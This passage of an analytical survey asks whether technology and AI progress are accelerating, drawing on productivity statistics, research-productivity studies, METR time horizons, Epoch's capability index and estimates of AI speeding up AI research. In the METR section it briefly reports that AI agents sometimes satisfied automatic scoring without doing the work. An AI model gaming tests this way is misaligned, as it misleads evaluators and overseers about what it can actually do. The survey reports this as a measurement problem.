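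In Kremer's theory, limited land keeps people poor as their numbers rise. Once land mattered less, the theory's second equation no longer described the economy, and output could rise much faster than population. The industrial revolution was therefore a change in how growth works, which no one could have predicted by fitting a curve to earlier centuries. This favours Garfinkel's view but doesn't settle the matter, because growth was already picking up before the take-off. English productivity had been rising for two centuries, and world population growth had sped up from about 0.2% a year in 1650 to nearly 0.6% in 1800. Garfinkel himself notes that coal hardly mattered until the nineteenth century. In the historian Robert Allen's account, which Garfinkel cites, a gradual build-up produced a fairly sudden change. Allen argues that expanding trade raised English wages, that high wages and cheap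 coal made it worth inventing machines to save labour, and that the machines then kept growth going.

People who agree about what happened can also disagree about how large a repeat would be. If growth rises from 0.1% to 1% a year, it becomes ten times as fast but gains only 0.9 percentage points. If growth is 2% today, a tenfold increase would bring it to 20% a year, while a gain of 0.9 points would bring it to 2.9%. In July 2026, the economist Matt Clancy estimated that an acceleration as large, by his measure, as that of the industrial revolution would now bring growth to about 2.8% a year. At that rate, output would double every 25 years, whereas in Hanson's next mode it would double in about two weeks.

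## Whether technological progress has slowed since the 1970s

Growth kept speeding up long after the industrial revolution began. British income per person grew by about 0.2% a year before 1700, while American output per person grew by almost 2.5% a year between 1920 and 1970 (Gordon 2018, *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation*). Then growth slowed in the United States, western Europe and the richer parts of East Asia. Economists mostly study this slowdown in the United States because it has been at or near the technological frontier for a century, whereas a poorer country can grow quickly by copying what others have invented.

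### Productivity since 1920

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises when technology improves, but also when workers get more machines or better education. Total factor productivity (TFP) is what remains after subtracting those other contributions, so it also includes any measurement errors.

The first row of the table covers the whole economy and comes from Gordon, whose book supplies the TFP figure. The other rows cover the business sector and use data compiled by the economist John Fernald. The Federal Reserve published the figures up to 1995, and the later ones come from Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*.

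| Period | Labour productivity, growth per year | TFP, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 2.8% | 1.9% |
| 1948–1973 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| 1974–1995 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Output per hour doubles in 22 years at 3.2% annual growth, but takes 47 years at 1.5%. The slowdown was also abrupt. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, TFP growth falls from 2.0% a year in 1960–1973 to zero in 1973–1981. The only long revival came with computers and the internet, and estimates of its size differ. Gordon's book puts TFP growth in 1994–2004 at about 1.0%, half of Li's figure for nearly the same years.

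The slowdown is partly due to the levelling off of the rise in Americans' years of education. But Gordon finds that productivity growth fell far more than this can explain. The number of new patents rose over the same period, so he concludes that innovation continued but added less to output.

### The figures for 2026

American labour productivity has grown by an average of 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is well above the 1.5% average of 2007–2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. Growth reached an annualised rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, but a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend. The bureau's preliminary estimate for the same quarter was 3.6%, and growth over the full year was 2.4%.

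Productivity can also rise without better technology when firms run their workers and machines harder. A factory that adds a night shift gets more out of the same building, and staff who skip their breaks produce more in each recorded hour. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) series estimates this effect and removes it. In the year to mid-2026, labour productivity grew by about 2% and TFP by 1.1%, but TFP adjusted for this effect fell by 0.4%.

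American technology very probably did not get worse that year. The adjustment is an estimate, and errors that cancel out over a decade can dominate the figure for a single year. Averages over several years are more reliable, and Li's figure of 0.7% since 2023 already includes the adjustment. More investment and harder use of workers and machines accounted for 1.3 percentage points of the 2.5% growth in labour productivity over those years.

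Economists can trace little of the pickup to AI so far. Li found that, of the four industries that have adopted AI most, only professional services had increased its contribution to growth more than other industries had. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* also points out that labour productivity picked up after 2023, before the boom in AI investment, so the equipment bought in that boom cannot have caused it. Data centres have mostly raised demand so far, because firms are paying for capacity that doesn't yet produce much.

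This doesn't rule out a boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance that the United States was in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, and 21% based on adjusted TFP. With data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was well under way, labour productivity again gave the more optimistic result, and again neither measure was conclusive. But even a full repeat of that boom would only bring labour productivity growth back to about its post-war rate.

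### More researchers for the same growth

Slower growth would be easy to explain if there were fewer researchers, but there are many more. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means how much growth each researcher produces. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives a measure of effort rather than a headcount. For the United States as a whole, effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that pace, research productivity halves every thirteen years, so the country must double its research effort every thirteen years to keep growth constant.

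National totals could be misleading, because if researchers had spread out over more kinds of product, the effort behind each one might not have risen. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single fields too. Their best-known case is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows roughly 35% a year. Keeping that up took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. By their identity, with only the 1971 level of effort, the count in 2014 would have been doubling about every 36 years. They found the same pattern in farming, where research to improve corn and soybean seeds rose more than 20-fold while yields kept growing at about the same rate.

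Moore's law is probably the most popular example of accelerating technology, but a doubling every two years is exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate rather than a rising one. The rate stayed constant only because research effort kept growing. In the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, a field that needs more and more researchers for constant growth has an r below 1 when their number is fixed, so its percentage growth rate would fall if the number of researchers stopped rising. Kurzweil's model of computing did not include such a decline, but in chips, his main example, the percentage gain per unit of research fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level.

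Transistor counts understate what chip researchers achieved, since some worked on lowering power use or improving reliability. That could account for part of the 18-fold rise, but hardly all of it.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) pose a more serious challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of American firms over 46 years to test separately whether researchers still produce ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. Patents per researcher rose. They found little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable. Growth unrelated to patenting fell. If they are right, the slowdown has causes outside research, and Bloom and colleagues' identity wrongly attributes it to researchers. But the result depends on a patent representing about as much invention now as in the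 1970s, and firms may simply have learnt to patent more of what they do.

Thomas Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022) finds that total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States and other countries has grown by roughly constant amounts since the Second World War, not by constant percentages. An index that gains one point a year grows by 1% when it stands at 100 but by only 0.5% when it stands at 200. On this view, a falling percentage growth rate needs no special explanation, but a steady rate would need one, and a rising rate even more so.

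### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) looked for a slowdown in research itself. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, they used citations to measure how disruptive 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million American patents were. They scored a paper as more disruptive if later authors cited it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it had made the earlier work obsolete.

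A paper's score is an average over all the later papers that cited it or any of its references within five years. Each later paper counts +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. If five later papers cite only the paper, two cite both and three cite only the references, the score is (5 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.3. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which gave physicists a practical way to calculate how electrons behave in materials, scores −0.22. Kohn won a Nobel Prize for that line of work, so a paper with a low score can still be important.

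Between 1945 and 2010, the average score of papers fell by 92% in the social sciences and by almost 100% in the physical sciences. The average score of patents fell by 79% to 92% between 1980 and 2010, depending on the field.

Much of this decline may come from gaps in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so any citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Older records are more likely to have such gaps. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that papers and patents with no recorded references produce most of the decline. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, attributed 88% of the decline in patent disruptiveness to a similar problem. The patent data left out all references to patents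 from before 1976, which made patents from around 1980 appear to have few predecessors.

Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains when they remove works without references, even in their critics' data, which they said had nearly three times as many such works as their own data. Both sides could be partly right, since a decline can be real and still be much smaller than 92%. Reference lists have also got longer, so later papers are more likely to cite an earlier paper's references by chance, which lowers the earlier paper's score without any change in the science.

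In the original data, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents stayed nearly constant while the total number rose enormously, which is why average disruptiveness fell. This resembles Bloom and colleagues' finding that much more research effort produced about the same output. However, the index is much weaker evidence of a slowdown than the productivity statistics.

### What the statistics miss

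Productivity figures depend on price indexes. If spending on lamps rises by 10%, statisticians have to estimate how much of that is higher prices and how much is more or better light. The economist William Nordhaus showed how badly wrong such estimates can be in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). He priced the light itself rather than the lamps and fuel. For the ancient world, he burned sesame oil in a Roman lamp and measured the light it gave.

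The price of light fell by about 0.06% a year between Babylonian times and the early 1800s, by 2.3% a year in the nineteenth century and by 6.3% a year in the twentieth. This is real acceleration in something people have wanted for thousands of years. Conventional price indexes miss nearly all of this fall in price. Nordhaus estimated that they overstated the rise in the price of light since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

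If statistics miss this much, growth is probably faster than it looks, but that can explain the slowdown only if they miss more now than they did before 1970. *Productivity and progress* (Modica, 2017), a review of Gordon's book, mentions that the official American price index didn't include cars until 1935, when they had already transformed daily life. The index also missed most of the value of running water, sewers and the fall in infant deaths. Gordon thinks the index has improved since, especially for electronics, so the true slowdown could be larger than the official one.

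People who suspect that official statistics miss some output usually point to free online services. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017), the economist Chad Syverson tested whether this could explain the slowdown. If productivity had kept growing after 2004 as fast as it did in the decade before, the American economy would have been about $3 trillion larger by 2016, or some $9,000 per person per year. Estimates of what the internet was worth to its users beyond what they paid fell far short of that. Mismeasurement is therefore a poor explanation for the slowdown, though it is still a good reason to distrust the measured level of growth.

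### Technologies that got cheaper very quickly

Some technologies have improved far faster than the economy as a whole. Computing power per dollar doubles in well under two years, though by Kurzweil's own figures it doubled faster in 2000 than it does now. Our World in Data reports that the inflation-adjusted price of solar panels fell about 12% a year, from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019. Each doubling of total installed capacity cut the price by about 20%. If that relationship holds, prices fall faster only when installation speeds up, so part of the progress comes from the size of the market rather than faster invention.

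Gene sequencing is the clearest case of acceleration, and also of how it can end. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked the cost of sequencing a human genome since 2001, when it was about $95 million. At first the cost took roughly 20 months to halve. After laboratories switched to a new method around the start of 2008, it halved about every eight months and reached $1,245 in late 2015. The next halving took around five years. This is the S-curve Kurzweil describes, followed by a wait for the next method. Extrapolating the trend measured in 2012 would have given a cost of less than a dollar by 2022, but the actual cost was $525.

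### How quickly people take up new technology

People do start using new technologies sooner than they once did. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over almost two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but they adopted newer technologies much sooner.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, has spread faster still. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 less than two years after the release of ChatGPT and found that 39% had used generative AI. The internet took two years to reach 20%, and the personal computer took three. But they found that generative AI had spread at work only about as fast as the personal computer did.

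A technology's first use is a poor guide to how much people rely on it, as the table shows for the United States. The units differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Technology | First use | Intensive use |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, on sale from 1882 | 8% of homes after 25 years, 68% after 48 | Electric motors supplied about 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1899 and over half by 1919 |
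| Internet, commercial from 1995 | 20% of adults after 2 years | About 1% of retail sales online in 2000, 16% in 2024 |
| Generative AI, widely available from late 2022 | 39% of adults in under 2 years | 1.3% to 5.4% of work hours in late 2024 |

The figure for work hours comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and experts expect it to be about 18% by 2030, according to Money and Banking. Adoption has continued since 2024. In Yardeni Research's *Fed Officials on AI* (2026), a digest of speeches, one Federal Reserve official reports that the share of workers using AI rose from 30% to 45% in about six months of 2025. Another reports that 79% of large firms used it that year, up from 33% in 2023, but a firm can count as a user even if only one department has tried a chatbot.

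ChatGPT's record speed of adoption was also partly due to the internet. People could try it for free on phones and computers they already owned. Electricity had no such head start, because someone had to build a power station, lay cables and wire the house before a family could switch on a light.

More intensive use will not necessarily follow at the same speed. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that new technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but that the gap in how much people use them has widened. Within firms, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects checking to be the obstacle. He argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that AI makes plausible mistakes, so someone with expertise has to verify its work, which can take as much time as the AI saved. Checking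 should take less time as AI gets more reliable, but it helps explain how most large firms can use a technology that barely shows up in the statistics.

### Why the measures disagree

One technology can progress quickly while overall progress is slow, because each industry affects the total only in proportion to its size. The Cato Institute notes that the industries that produce information technology have made up only about 2.5% of American output since World War II, but accounted for most TFP growth after the early 1970s. If productivity rises by 20% a year in an industry of that size and stays flat everywhere else, the economy's productivity rises by 0.5% a year, which matches the actual rate since 2005. Housing, education, care and construction are much larger industries and have changed much less.

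| Measure | Growth rate since about 1970 |
|---|---|
| US labour productivity | Lower than before, except in 1996–2004; recently back to its long-run average |
| US total factor productivity | Lower than before, except in 1996–2004; still low |
| Growth per researcher | Falling, though the cause is in dispute |
| Disruptiveness of papers and patents | Falling on average, perhaps by much less than first reported |
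| Computing power per dollar | Very high, with no clear rise since 2000 |
| Cost of gene sequencing | Fell faster and faster until about 2015, then slowly |
| First use of new technologies | Faster |
| Intensive use of new technologies | Unclear |

The last fifty years are evidence against acceleration in technology's overall effect on output per hour of work. Better measurement might raise the estimated growth rate in every period, but nobody has shown that it would turn the slowdown into a speed-up. The evidence for acceleration is stronger for particular technologies, but even they usually improve at a very high steady rate or in a burst that ends. However, none of these series would have shown much early sign of a change that began in a small industry. In 1900, when electric motors were still rare in factories, nobody could have told from American productivity statistics that the fastest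 half-century of growth was about to begin.

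## Whether AI progress itself is speeding up

The AI industry is small enough that it could speed up without visibly affecting productivity statistics, so we have to measure AI progress directly. AI systems are certainly improving quickly, but whether the rate of improvement is steady or rising is harder to tell, because that requires a unit of capability. Researchers have tried using hours of human work, a common scale for many tests, and how well a model predicts text.

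### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). To measure its tasks' length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, it counts as a four-hour task. For some tasks, METR has only an estimate.

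According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI tries each of more than a hundred tasks six times. It succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. If an AI has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, its odds of success are 4 to 1 on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 on an eight-hour task and even on a 16-hour task.

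The name is a little misleading, because the horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. AIs usually finish several times faster than people. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

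In March 2025 METR compared different curves for models released since 2019. An exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, so at that point the data showed steady growth with no sign of a mathematical singularity. METR (2026) then revised the tasks, and the newer models' growth looked faster:

| Models released | Tasks used | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | original | 196 days | 3.6 times |
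| Since 2019 | revised | 197 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | revised | 131 days | 6.9 times |

A forum post on the revision, *METR Time Horizons*, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 110 days, up from about threefold a year before 2024. In 2025, METR had suggested that the doubling time since 2024 might be three to five months, but it based this on only six models.

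Growth since 2023 is faster than the long-run average with either set of tasks, but the size of the speed-up depends heavily on which tasks METR chose. Adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth but barely changed the estimate for the whole period.

The test is running out of tasks long enough to measure the strongest models. In October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, listed Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and the strongest models METR had measured at probably 16 hours or more, though their 80% horizons were only three to four hours. METR has warned since May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating also affects the results. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate,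 for example because the AI had satisfied the automatic scoring without doing the work. Because the shortage of long tasks can hide progress and cheating can exaggerate it, the time horizon is a poor guide to progress since the spring of 2026. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

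### One scale for many tests

Most AI tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many of them into one score. Ho and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* publishes the results. The index uses item response theory, which examiners also use to compare students who sat different papers. In the form that Epoch uses for mathematics questions, the formula is

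chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1 and b is 0, a model with ability 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% at ability 1, 88% at 2 and 95% at 3. These equal steps in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in the test score. Models and tests share one scale, so a model can get an ability score without taking every test, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

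Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used this index to look for a change of pace, along with the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure. They ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, and for the time horizon Epoch used the logarithm, so that a straight line means exponential growth. The test worked like a series of small forecasts:

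1. Fit each curve to the models released up to some date, such as June 2024.
2. Use it to predict the scores of models released over the next six months, and record the errors.
3. Add one more model to the data and repeat.
4. Pick the curve with the smallest average error, then check whether dropping a few data points would change the winner.

This is a better test than how well a curve fits past data, since a flexible curve can fit almost any data and still predict badly. Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for earlier models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no speed-up. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused their training on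 those conditions.

The growth rate rose, which is acceleration in the strict sense. The best-fitting pattern is a single rise around late 2024 followed by a new steady rate, and a one-off rise gives no reason to expect another. However, several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch could not rule out a rate that keeps rising.

The latest scores are slight evidence of a continuing rise. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say this is higher than the trend for reasoning models would have predicted, but is just one data point. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch gives Astra only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

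*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises the deeper problem that nobody knows whether a five-point gain on an AI index is always the same amount of improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming on a cold day or a hot one. Without equal units, Lewis argues, we can say that one model is better than another but not whether capability is accelerating. Time horizons have the same problem, since going from one hour to two might be a much bigger or much smaller improvement than going from eight to 16.

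Lewis is right that the amount of acceleration depends on the scale. A different scale on the vertical axis could straighten a gradual bend in a graph. But a smooth change of scale cannot create a sudden corner, so if the pace really did change within a few months in 2024, the choice of units does not explain it. There are too few models to be sure that the graph has a corner rather than a bend.

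### Better algorithms or more computing power

AI models can improve because companies train them with more computing power or use that power more efficiently. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so matching a given model takes about a sixth as much computing power after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. That is very fast, but progress in efficiency would be accelerating only if the yearly gain were itself growing.

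Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gives algorithms even more of the credit. Jared Kaplan, who can see private training figures as Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outsiders had usually guessed higher, which would lead them to give algorithms too little credit. Kaplan still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. One reason is that researchers need it to test new algorithms, so the two causes are hard to separate.

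The world's supply of AI chips doesn't explain the speed-up either, because its growth slowed just as progress on the tests sped up. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023.

Companies did change how they use their computing power. Reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for correct answers. "METR Time Horizons" suggests that time horizons grew so fast because companies were rapidly moving computing power into this kind of training. Raising its share of the total from 1% to 50% multiplies the computing power it gets by fifty, on top of any growth in the total, but companies can do that only once. According to the post, progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Fable 5.2's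 score shows no sign of that slowdown so far.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for a simpler measure of progress, which is how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This is measured as perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published graphs of this measure, and both show newer models predicting text better.

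Perplexity is clearly defined and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions, but it leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that among downloadable models that were equally good at predicting text, scores on Epoch's index still rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best downloadable models. If the leading companies' models are similar, perplexity misses about half of all progress, including the part most likely to have sped up.

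### Mathematics

The change has been most obvious in mathematics. Tier 4, the top level of Epoch's FrontierMath test, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best AI solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch declared the test used up.

The jump shows that AI has improved a lot, but steady progress could also have produced it. In Epoch's formula, with a = 1, a gain of five units of ability can raise a score from 8% to 92%. The previous five units would have raised it from less than 0.1% to 8%, and few people would have noticed. Any test with a narrow range of difficulty will show years of scores near zero followed by a sudden rise. Epoch's mathematics index is better evidence because it puts easy and hard tests on one scale, and it showed a speed-up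 by April 2026.

The results of autumn 2026 rule out the explanation that models do well on tests because their makers train them on similar questions, since there was no existing proof of the Riemann hypothesis for an AI to memorise. OpenAI also released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to the study of how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. But these proofs don't show that progress sped up. Steady improvement would also have produced them eventually, and several famous problems may need roughly the same level of ability, in which case they could be solved close together.

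There are also good reasons to expect AI to improve faster in mathematics than elsewhere. A proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, can check an AI's proof with very little computation. During training, the AI can therefore practise on huge numbers of problems and get a reliable reward each time. After training, it can make many attempts at a problem and keep only the proofs that pass. An AI that finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a thousand has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts, but this is only useful if the correct proofs can be identified.

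Mathematics also has almost none of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Epoch notes that the three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, and that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

I. J. Good's feedback loop would begin with AI making AI researchers more productive, but that gain in productivity is surprisingly hard to measure. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster (*METR's developer productivity research*, 2026). This result makes it hard to trust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

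The tools soon got better, but METR's (2026) follow-up experiment failed because many programmers didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though they chose the tasks themselves and were paid $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for that reason. The experiment was therefore missing the people and tasks that AI would probably help most, so it likely underestimated how much AI speeds up work.

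Surveys have the opposite problem. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions badly. AI can also increase the speed of work by more than it increases its value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard. AI might make the job many times faster, but the researcher might not have built the dashboard at all without it, so the gain in value is much smaller.

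Output figures are impressive but hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that each researcher was therefore getting more than twice as much done. Kwa assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, but AI may write longer or less useful code. Kwa also noted that others at METR disagreed with the conclusion.

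The most thorough investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. METR depends on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although the companies give it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

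The "twice as fast" estimate is much less precise than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report was 1.97 by METR's calculation.

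### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose growing training compute and better algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. For the total to double to four without faster growth in compute, algorithms must contribute three. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute, then tripling that progress with the same experiment compute takes nine times as much labour.

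Cotra estimates that this first step takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess for the current total is ten times, and Anthropic's staff informally put it at about twelve. Earlier in the year, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold gain very unlikely, meaning that AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour. Either AI became far more useful within months, or the doubling has other causes too.

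Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks extra compute for experiments is one of those causes. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used to train models, which is a different thing. Tadepalli uses the formula

progress in algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A company would need more than seven times as much labour to triple progress with labour alone, but only three times as much if it also tripled its research compute. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly got faster would have strong reason to buy them more compute, and that counting this extra compute reduces AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. That is still a large share, but an AI company cannot keep tripling its spending on experiments for long without much more money and many more chips.

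The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. Almost nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because AI agents were still too weak. Anthropic may therefore have simply got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. This would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies.

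The industry's leader can make the whole industry seem to accelerate. For example, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing at a fairly steady three to four times a year, and Anthropic's at about ten. The total grew faster because Anthropic became a larger part of it, even though neither company's own growth sped up.

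Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out, since adding them raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. But a higher estimate is consistent with either a rate that rose once or one that is still rising, and it doesn't identify the cause. Anthropic's progress should settle at its new rate if nostalgebraist is right, but keep speeding up as the models improve if AI is the main cause. Another year or two of scores would probably be enough to tell which.

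### Faster AI and faster technology

AI progress can speed up without technology in general doing the same. METR uses tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result. It has also found exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several powers of ten, so an AI that can do programming tasks that take a person two days may only manage tasks that take minutes in some other job.

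Falling prices should help AI spread. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology did. Biologists now report using language models almost as often as specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They use the language models to read the literature, write and code, but the cells in their experiments grow no faster than before.

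## Whether AI that does research and work would make growth explode

When AI improves AI, each improvement adds to the supply of researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find, because it uses up one of the easier ideas. AI progress explodes only if the added researchers more than make up for the added difficulty. Even then, the wider economy grows much faster only if AI also does most of the work of turning ideas into goods and services.

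### The ideas equation

Economists usually weigh these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995. MacAskill and Moorhouse used it for their century in a decade, and Ord writes it as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. λ falls further below 1 when researchers duplicate more of each other's work, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly.

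If L stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls as A rises, which is why chip companies needed more and more researchers to keep Moore's law going.

AI changes the equation because better technology now also means more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much work it does on a given stock of chips, and let C be the computing power available for research. If AIs do all the research, the amount of labour is L = CA, since AI that is twice as efficient can do twice as much work on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

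dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

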